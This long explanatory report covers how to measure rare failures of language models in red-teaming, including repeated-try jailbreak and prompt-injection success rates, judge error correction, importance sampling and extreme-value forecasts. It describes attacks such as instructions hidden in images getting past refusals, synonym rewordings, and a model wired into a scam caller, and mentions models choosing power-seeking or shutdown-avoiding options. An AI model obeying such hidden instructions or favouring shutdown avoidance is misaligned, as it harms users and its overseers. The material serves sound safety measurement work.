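Attacks also need to be compared against a fair baseline. In another comparison, 17 jailbreak methods each had about 50 tries per request, while the unaltered requests had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% against that model, and most below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

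Schaeffer and colleagues found that the simple formula, which assumes every try has the same independent chance of failure, can't convert an average rate for one try into a rate for many when some requests are much riskier than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested the model with strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for 100 would be 99%. Feng and colleagues show that when the chance of failure varies between requests, the share of requests that have not yet produced a failure can shrink much more slowly than the formula predicts. A report should therefore give results for several numbers of tries.

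How a search is arranged can affect the results even when attacks get the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. One repeatedly rewrote each request, generating up to 25 answers and choosing among the final five. The other wrapped the request in a story and got a single answer. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. This change also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

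Settings can change the result just as much. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's chat service, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, than through the developer interface without such instructions.

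Success rates also depend on the type of attack. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks from an automated red-teaming model succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Someone comparing OpenAI's product with a rival could use either rate.

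Companies' published results are hard to compare for the same reasons. When VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents from around spring 2026, Anthropic had tested prompt injection in four kinds of use and reported how attack success grew with more attempts. OpenAI had given a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, so a buyer could not have ranked the three from these documents.

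### When false alarms outnumber failures

Even a very accurate judge can ruin a search for rare failures. Suppose a product never fails, and its judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. If a tester samples one answer to each query, the judge will flag about 0.01% of the queries. If the tester instead samples 10,000 answers to each query and counts any query with at least one flag as a failure, about 63% of the queries will count as failures. The product would wrongly appear to have a hidden weakness on most queries.

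Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, so their experiment faced this danger. The results for one model, Olmo-3-7B, are somewhat reassuring because only 17.9% of requests had even one flagged answer. If the judge's false alarms were spread evenly across that model's answers, they must have been rarer than about one in 50,000, or more requests would have had a flagged answer. The judge could have made more mistakes on other models' answers, so this doesn't settle how many of their failures were real.

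*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used more than 6,000 human labels to assess automated judges and found them only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and keeps the one most likely to be harmful had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't mean that these judges get half of all answers wrong.

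For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful. False alarms often affected repeated sampling less than single answers. Most of the successful runs contained several flagged answers, so at least one was probably harmful. Repeated sampling helps when a query fails often enough to produce several real failures, but its results are misleading when real failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes.

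The easiest remedy is for people to read the answers the judge flags. Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests make 3.13 million, too many for anyone to read. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would add only about 313 wrong flags, which a small team could check in a few days. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the millions of answers that the judge passed.

Using more than one automated judge, as Wan and colleagues suggest, is a sensible way to test whether a conclusion holds, but it helps less than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with people.

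### Measuring the judge's error

If people label a sample of answers, a team can estimate how often its judge is wrong and adjust the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that researchers also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to failures, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

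where the detection rate is the share of real failures that the judge catches.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 50 of them dangerous. The judge catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous answers and 199 safe ones, or 2.44% of the total, almost five times the true rate of 0.5%. The formula gives the true rate, since (2.44 − 2) / (90 − 2) is 0.5%. This judge would overestimate any true rate below about 17% and underestimate any above it.

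The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the team has estimated the judge's error. If pharmacists labelled 500 answers as safe and the judge had flagged ten of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.7%. Even if the team knew the detection rate exactly, the corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 1.6%. For a rare failure, having people check the flagged answers is usually better than relying on the formula alone. The formula also depends on the human labels being correct, so it can't be used to resolve a disagreement about what counts as harm.

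Comparing two products requires a separate estimate of the judge's error for each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one estimate of the judge's error fits every model, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better.

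### What a report should state

A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need a success rate. One confirmed example of the assistant giving a dangerous dose is enough to start a repair. But a team that publishes a percentage should give readers enough information to interpret it. For the pharmacy's first round, that might look like this:

| What to state | The pharmacy's entry |
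|---|---|
| Criterion | Advice that a pharmacist would expect to injure a customer who followed it |
| Judge | A named version of a model, with its full instructions; scores of 7 or more out of 10 count as failures |
| Judge's measured error | Pharmacists read the four flagged answers and 200 others; they confirmed all four and found no missed failures |
| Number of tries | One answer to each question |
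| Settings | The complete product with its filters on, at the default temperature |
| Source of the queries | 1,000 questions written by the red team, five for each combination of medicine, customer and language |
| Result | Four failures in 1,000 answers, or 0.4% |

The entry on the judge's error matters because the true failure rate could be well above the reported 0.4%. The pharmacists found no missed failures in 200 answers the judge had passed, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with failures in up to 1.5% of all the answers it passed, nearly four times the reported rate. They could narrow this range by reading more answers chosen at random. They could also read the answers that scored 5 or 6, where missed failures are most likely, but they would have to report that sample separately. The source of the queries matters just as much, because without it a reader might mistake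 0.4% for the rate customers will encounter.

Nguyen and colleagues would add much more, including the rules for stopping a search and any help from other models. They also want the final count to use a different judge from the one that guided the search, since a search can end up exploiting its judge's mistakes. Above all, they ask researchers to keep every query, answer and score. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.

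## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A good search concentrates on the queries most likely to cause failures, so its results overstate how often customers will meet one. The pharmacy's team could correct for this if it knew how heavily it had favoured each kind of question. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions, 500 of them about taking two medicines together, and gets 75 dangerous answers, all to those 500. If only one customer question in 1,000 is about combining medicines, the team asked about the subject 500 times as often as customers do, so each failure should count as 1/500. The 75 failures then come to 0.15 per 1,000 customer questions, or 0.015%, compared with 7.5% from a plain count. The true rate could still be higher, because by the rule of three, finding no failures in the other 500 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on questions of that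 kind.

Most searches don't allow this correction. An automated attacker keeps changing its queries according to what has worked, and nobody knows how likely a customer is to type any one of them. The alternative is to sample at random and count the failures, which soon becomes expensive. After n answers, the typical error in the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is about

1 / √(n × p)

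If each answer has probability p of failing, n answers will contain n × p failures on average. Estimating p with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means a million answers if p is 0.0001 and 100 billion if p is one in a billion. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model, has the same difficulty with very rare failures.

### A first test on very small models

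*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem precisely enough to test solutions. Given a model, an exact procedure for drawing random inputs and a yes-or-no test of the output, the task is to estimate how often the result is yes when random sampling would almost never find such a case.

They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most probable next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few to expect one occurrence by chance.

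The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the chosen token, then discounted each one according to how much more likely the search had made it, as in the pharmacy example. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate probabilities this way, as long as someone can compute the discounts.

They also tried methods that can estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the chosen token. These methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the unusual values that would produce the token. They did better than random sampling but not better than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still want better versions, because a search misses any inputs it can't find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can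 work out an input from its output. No search would find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random.

A single token is an unrealistic failure because a developer could easily block it. Later researchers have tried to estimate how often a whole answer is harmful.

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and estimate its elicitation probability, p(x). They make a variant of the model that fails more often, sample answers from the variant and have a judge mark the failures. Each failure then gets a weight: the original model's probability of writing that exact answer, divided by the variant's probability of writing it. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

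p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i w_i h_i, where w_i = P_original(answer i) / P_variant(answer i)

and h_i is 1 if answer i is a failure and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the variant writes a certain harmful answer once in 50 tries and the original writes it once in 100,000. The answer appears 2,000 times as often in the variant's sample as it would in the original's, so each appearance gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.02, or 1/2,000. Correcting every harmful answer in the same way makes the estimate right on average, provided the variant has some chance of writing every harmful answer that the original could write.

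The table compares the two ways of spending 500 samples when p(x) is 0.0001 and the variant fails 20% of the time.

| | Sampling the original | Sampling the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 500 answers | 0.05 | 100 |
| Average weight of a failure | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Average estimate | 0.05 × 1 / 500 = 0.0001 | 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001 |

Both estimates are right on average, but any single test that samples the original gives a useless estimate. About 95% of the time there are no failures, and the estimate is zero. If there is one failure, the estimate is 0.002, which is 20 times too high. Sampling the variant produces about 100 failures to average over.

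Angell and colleagues tried this on the same five open models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. They took 1,000 answers per request from the variant, and most of the estimates agreed with a direct count from 10,000 of the original model's answers. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and the saving was greater for rarer failures. It also worked for innocent questions where the failure was inventing an answer, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist.

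These comparisons cover only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 direct answers, because the researchers left out requests where the direct count was zero. Some of their estimates are far too small to confirm with that many answers, including one of about one in 200 billion and the earlier figure of one in 7 million for a request to Llama-3.1-8B. The high estimates are better supported. When the researchers directly sampled the rewordings they had estimated to be most dangerous, harmful answers did appear sooner.

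Calculating the weights requires the probability that each of the two models assigned to every token in the answer. Angell and colleagues also altered the model's internal workings to make the variant, so they needed a complete copy of the model. A developer can do this with its own model, and anyone can do it with an open-weight one. The pharmacy probably rents its model through an interface that provides neither the probabilities nor a copy of the model, so it would have to ask the model's developer to run the test.

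A judge's mistakes can distort this estimate more than a direct count. In the worked example, about 400 of the variant's 500 answers are safe. The original is more likely than the variant to give a safe answer, so the average weight of a safe answer is 0.9999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of them typically adds 1.25 / 500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability. People should read the flagged answers with the largest weights, which should be few, before trusting the result.

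### When the variant fails in different ways

Importance sampling works well only if the variant fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can give a dangerous answer by naming too high a dose or by leaving out a warning, each with a probability of 0.00005. The variant often names too high a dose, but it leaves out the warning with a probability of only 0.00001. A sample of 500 answers will almost always contain no missing warnings, and the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true total. If one missing warning appears, its weight will be 0.00005 / 0.00001, or 5. It will add 5 / 500, or 0.01, to the estimate, which will then be about 100 times the true total.

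Long answers make the weights harder to control, because the probabilities of all their tokens multiply. A variant that is 5% more likely than the original to produce each of 200 tokens is about 17,000 times more likely to produce the whole answer. Two harmful answers can therefore have very different weights even if the variant changes their token probabilities by only slightly different amounts, and a few answers can then dominate the estimate.

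Angell and colleagues' method builds and adjusts the variant using examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is extremely rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the variant with a substitute signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent giving itself extra permissions and deleting important data, the signal might be the probability that it issues a delete command. The training also penalises the variant for moving away from the original, and the penalty grows when the observed weights become too uneven.

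The substitute signal can include harmless cases, such as a delete command without the extra permissions, which only waste samples. Leaving out some of the failures is worse, because the variant may then rarely produce them. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't rule this out. The weights may look reassuringly even because the missing failures never appeared in the sample.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In most of them, a particular token had to appear somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens, which let the researchers calculate accurate true probabilities for comparison. For events on the small model GPT-2 with probabilities below one in 10 million, they took 128 samples per estimate from the trained variant. On average across these events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.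 For token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, direct sampling needed over 800 times as much computing as the method, even counting the computing used to train the variant.

Training a variant is wasteful when the event is fairly common. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. The larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and a token's appearance is much easier to define than a dangerous answer. The reduction in computation for a real safety failure could therefore be very different, especially if nobody can think of a good substitute signal.

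In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested what happens when the variant misses some kinds of failure. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. One task was to compare two secret strings without letting the time taken reveal anything about them. The model rarely got this wrong even before the training, so 2,000 tries before and 2,000 after would typically show no mistakes, and a tester couldn't tell whether the training had helped.

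Their method uses a range of variants of the model that fail more and more often. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in nearly a straight line. They find that part without judging any answers, by measuring how far each variant's answers have moved from the original model's. They then sample 1,024 answers from a single variant, count the failures, and extend the line back to the original model to estimate its failure rate. They can get the line's slope without testing a second variant by calculating how the probability of each failing answer changes along the range.

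For example, suppose the variant four steps above the original model fails 10% of the time and each step down divides the rate by five. The original then fails with probability 0.1 / 5^4, or 0.00016. If the fine-tuned model is one step below the original, its failure probability is 0.000032.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. Their importance-sampling estimates were usually more accurate than the straight line when the variant had reproduced nearly all of the insecure programs that the target model wrote. In one case the variant had reproduced none of them, and the importance-sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while the straight line was too high by a factor of about 1.3.

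The straight line can also be far off, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. A tester can't know in advance whether a variant will reproduce the right failures, but can calculate both estimates from the same 1,024 answers. A large gap between them is a warning that at least one is wrong. The evidence so far comes from one model writing short pieces of code. The method also needs the model's token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning.

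### Subset simulation

Testers who can see only a product's answers need a different method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of failure. The method breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common steps. The tester needs a score for how bad each answer is, as well as a yes-or-no judgment.

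The tester starts with 1,000 random queries and ranks the answers by severity. The worst 100 set a threshold that a random query passes with a probability of about 0.1. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 queries, keeping a change only if the new answer also passes the threshold, until there are again 1,000 queries. The worst tenth of these set a stricter threshold, and the process repeats until enough answers count as failures. The final probability is the product of the shares that passed each step. With three steps of 0.1 and a last step in which 30% of the answers are failures, it is

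0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Each new round keeps the 100 queries that passed and adds 900, so the whole estimate takes 3,700 answers. Direct sampling would find about one failure, on average, in 3,700 answers. Subset simulation ends with about 300, although many come from closely related queries and so provide less information than 300 independent failures would.

The changes have to follow the original distribution of queries, apart from the rule about the threshold. Each round then provides an approximately fair sample of all the queries beyond that threshold, so the shares can be multiplied. An ordinary search would not provide such a sample, because it would keep whichever changes made the answers worse.

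Eshra and colleagues measured two failures that waste time and money: writing more than 20,000 tokens in response to a short query, and repeating text almost endlessly. They tested ten open models for both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong answers only. The table gives the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting.

| Length reached | Share of the previous group |
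|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying these shares gives a probability of 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens with a probability of about 0.013, roughly one in 76. In nearly all of those cases, it used its entire allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. On the same distribution of queries, the probabilities for the open models ranged from about 0.001 to 1.

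In four of the open-model tests, the researchers repeated subset simulation five times and compared the results with direct sampling. The average estimate fell within the direct sample's margin of error in all four tests. The researchers don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures, where they couldn't check it.

These probabilities depend heavily on where the queries came from. The researchers used a small language model to turn random numbers into queries of 40 tokens each. This gave them an exact distribution to sample from and an easy way to make small changes to the queries, but the queries were not questions that people had asked. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

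Using a different language model to generate the queries changed some results by up to a hundredfold. Nemotron Nano, an open model from Nvidia, gave overlong answers to 54.5% of the queries from one generator and 0.93% of those from another. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of queries. Eshra and colleagues say their results are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often users will encounter these failures.

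Even a comparison between models can depend on the source of the test queries. On one set of queries, two recent open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, had similar rates of endless repetition, at 5.7% and 5.0%. On another set, Nemotron's rate was seven times as high as Qwen's.

The pharmacy's team could use subset simulation through an ordinary interface, but it would need a way to generate realistic customer questions and vary them slightly. It would also need a finer measure of danger than its ten-point scale. If 950 of the first 1,000 answers score 1, the scores don't identify the worst 100, because only 50 answers score higher and the other 50 would have to come from the tie. Measuring answer length mostly avoids this problem because two answers seldom have the same number of tokens.

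### Extreme-value forecasting

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst query will be once a product receives far more queries than anyone has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast this by extrapolating from the pattern among the worst queries in a small test. If the riskiest query in 1,000 is much worse than the riskiest in 100, the riskiest in 10,000 is likely to be worse still.

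They first convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that the difference between one in a million and one in 10,000 is easy to see. Any score also converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, however far someone extends the trend.

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. For many kinds of random quantity, the logarithm of the share above a high value falls in a straight line as the value rises. If this is true of the scores, then for some constants a and b,

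log(1/n) = aQ + b

Because log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues' paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it. To convert the score back to a probability, use

p = exp(−exp(−Q))

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. To illustrate with just two points, suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. The highest score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries.

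| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 0.017 (forecast) |

A quick way to check the table is to write the probabilities as powers of ten. The exponent shrinks by a third between the first probability, 10^−6, and the second, 10^−4, and by a third again at each later step, to −2.67 and then −1.78.

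The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. The researchers assume the pattern that produces a straight line, called the Gumbel distribution. They base this assumption on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so it is plausible but unproven.

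Forecasting works when risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. That assumption would fail for the invented product B, where all the failures come from one query in 10,000. About 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries would include no bad query, and the harmless ones would show no trend from which to forecast the failures.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Some of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were much further off, since their average error was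 equivalent to a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this in a single run of the model, but it doesn't count other ways of giving the same information. They therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5.

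Importance sampling can measure the probability of any harmful answer with less computation. Angell and colleagues combined it with extrapolation, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be a harder test.

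Jones and colleagues also forecast failures that involve no hostile user. They wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid a shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad option. A model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do during a task.

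A red team can use these forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that wants to find the single most dangerous query and can have either a cheap model write many queries or an expensive one write fewer. The expensive model cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. After a small trial of both models, the forecast identified the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, with larger errors for forecasts further ahead.

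Like the rule of three, the forecasts hold only if later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The researchers therefore suggest continuing to forecast after launch, using the queries the product actually receives. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test, while a popular product may receive millions of times as many queries.

The pharmacy's team could make a forecast from 1,000 questions drawn at random from its preview, but not from the 1,000 it wrote for its search. Asking each preview question 100 times would take 100,000 answers, ten times the team's budget. The team could reduce that number by stopping early on questions that clearly won't be among the ten worst. But even 100 answers per question are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million, and if fewer than ten questions produce any failures,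 the team won't have enough points to fit the line. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem and raised the number of answers to 500 per query.

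## How does red-teaming show where acceptable behaviour ends?

Test pilots use the word "envelope" for the combinations of speed, altitude and load in which an aircraft flies safely. If it flies too slowly the wings stall, and if it flies too fast the structure can shake itself apart. Engineers calculate where the edges should be, and the pilots approach them by flying slightly faster each time while the engineers check the measurements. The limits in an ordinary pilot's manual then leave a margin. For example, American rules for light aircraft long limited the maximum permitted speed to 90% of what test pilots had demonstrated.

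The behavioural envelope of an AI product is the set of conditions in which its probability of failure stays at or below a chosen limit, L:

envelope = { x : p(x) ≤ L }

Here x can be a single query or a kind of query, such as a request in Spanish after 20 exchanges. For a kind of query, p(x) is the average over all queries of that kind. A developer can use an envelope to decide which uses to allow, but not an average failure rate for the whole product.

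### Setting the limit

The limit on how often a failure may occur should depend on how bad the failure is. Developers can set it by dividing the number of failures they could tolerate by the number of uses. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 10,000 refill requests a day, and its pharmacists, who check every order, could correct 100 wrong ones. The limit for wrong refills is then 1%. If the assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and the pharmacy would accept at most one answer a year that gives a potentially fatal dose, the limit for those answers is about one in 36 million conversations.

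The assistant therefore has a different range of safe conditions for each kind of failure, and it should be used only where all these ranges overlap. A repair can widen one range and shrink another. For example, a stricter filter may block dangerous answers more often but also make the assistant refuse reasonable questions more often.

Some envelopes are also harder to map than others. A few hundred runs without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate under one condition is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 36 million would take about 110 million runs. For the worst harms, a team has to rely on the indirect estimates described in the previous section or restrict what the product can do.

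### From one failure to a boundary

Suppose a tester tells the pharmacy's assistant about two prescriptions, chats about other things for 40 exchanges and then asks it to reorder the first. The assistant orders the second. To find out how many exchanges it takes for this error to start appearing, the team changes only that number, keeps the prescriptions, the final request and the settings the same, and runs each version 1,000 times.

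| Exchanges in between | Wrong orders in 1,000 runs | Estimated p | 95% confidence interval | Against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003–0.56% | Inside |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.06–0.87% | Inside |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.35–1.6% | Undecided |
| 20 | 31 | 3.1% | 2.1–4.4% | Outside |
| 40 | 120 | 12% | 10–14% | Outside |

The edge probably lies between 5 and 20 exchanges. At 10 exchanges the estimate is below the 1% limit, but the interval extends above it. If the true probability there is 0.8%, the team would need roughly 8,000 runs to be confident that it is below the limit. The team may do better to treat 5 exchanges as the edge and use those runs elsewhere, since the five rows have already taken 5,000.

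The team could save runs by testing the shortest and longest lengths first and then repeatedly halving the gap between a safe length and an unsafe one. This works only if the risk rises steadily with length. If the risk rose, fell and rose again, halving could find one boundary and miss the others.

Changing one condition at a time also helps to explain the failure. If the extra exchanges had mentioned other medicines, the team wouldn't know whether the length of the conversation or the number of medicines had confused the assistant. Because the exchanges were neutral small talk, length is the more likely cause. The team can then go back to a short conversation and vary something else, such as the language, or whether the customer types the prescription or sends a photograph.

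Permissions need slightly different treatment because they affect the harm a failure does as well as its probability. An assistant that can only draft an order for the customer to approve may pick the wrong medicine as often as one that can place the order itself. But each mistake does less damage, so the pharmacy can accept a higher limit on the error rate, and the envelope widens without any change to the model.

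### Edges in software and on the road

Programmers have a similar technique called boundary-value testing. If a form should accept ages from 18 to 65, they try 17, 18, 65 and 66, because a common mistake is to write "more than 18" where the rule is "18 or more". Four runs may be enough because the specification gives the boundary and the program normally treats the same age the same way every time. Nobody specified how many exchanges the pharmacy's assistant should be able to handle, so its testers have to discover the boundary. Because its responses can vary, they need many runs at each step to see it.

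Stress-testing a self-driving car is a closer comparison. Testers simulate another car cutting in, then shorten the gap or make the road wetter until the self-driving car crashes. The conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain, which might exclude snow or unlit roads. A car that can stop safely when another cuts in 30 metres ahead will usually manage at 40 metres too, so testers can infer a good deal about the distances in between from a few measurements. Conversation length might have similarly predictable effects, but many of the conditions that change a language model's behaviour have no natural order.

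### Why the edge is ragged

Wording is the clearest example. Angell and colleagues found that even plain rewordings could greatly change how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. The table shows the results for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
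| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The riskiest versions mostly swapped ordinary words for synonyms. If the limit were one in 1,000, all three models would stay within it for the original request but far exceed it for a rewording with the same meaning. The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording would have changed the probability less.

The riskiest wording also varied between models. For this request, the same wording was riskiest for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was riskiest for Llama-3.1-8B. For a second request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the riskiest wording was different for each of the three models. A list of risky wordings for one model is therefore an unreliable guide to the risky wordings for another.

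Wordings don't fall along a scale, so a team can't find the limit by changing them in small steps. It can instead sample wordings and estimate what share exceed the limit. If one in 25 does, the team needs to try about 75 for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

This also weakens the pharmacy's table, because every run ended with the same request in the same words. With another phrasing, acceptable behaviour might end after 3 exchanges, or after 30. The team could have tested 20 phrasings with 50 runs each for the same effort. It would have learned more about what customers will experience, though less about each phrasing, and its confidence intervals would have to allow for the differences between phrasings.

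### New inputs and new abilities

Changing only the type of input can move a product from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both images and text. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the malicious instructions appeared as writing in an image. They attribute this to insufficient safety training. They don't give failure rates, so the size of the gap is unclear, but a team that had tested only typed requests would have overestimated the model's safety.

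Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude more broadly that new capabilities can bring new weaknesses. Once a model can read text in pictures, for example, it can also obey instructions hidden there. In the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. This makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to persuade to break its rules.

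A model can also gain capabilities from the software connected to it. In another operation, the team got a language model to play a scammer and connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, creating an automated scam caller that could hold a conversation. Testing the model only as a text chatbot would have missed this use.

When a developer adds image input to a text product, the old tests still apply to text-only use but don't cover how the product responds to images. Adding a new tool or a longer memory leaves the same kind of gap.

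### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft learned how conversation length can affect a chatbot's behaviour after it opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or emotional. In the best-known conversation, it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

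On 15 February Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Two days later Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and an answer, and users to 50 turns a day. After five turns, the earlier conversation was cleared and the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft said most people found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a later post it acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions.

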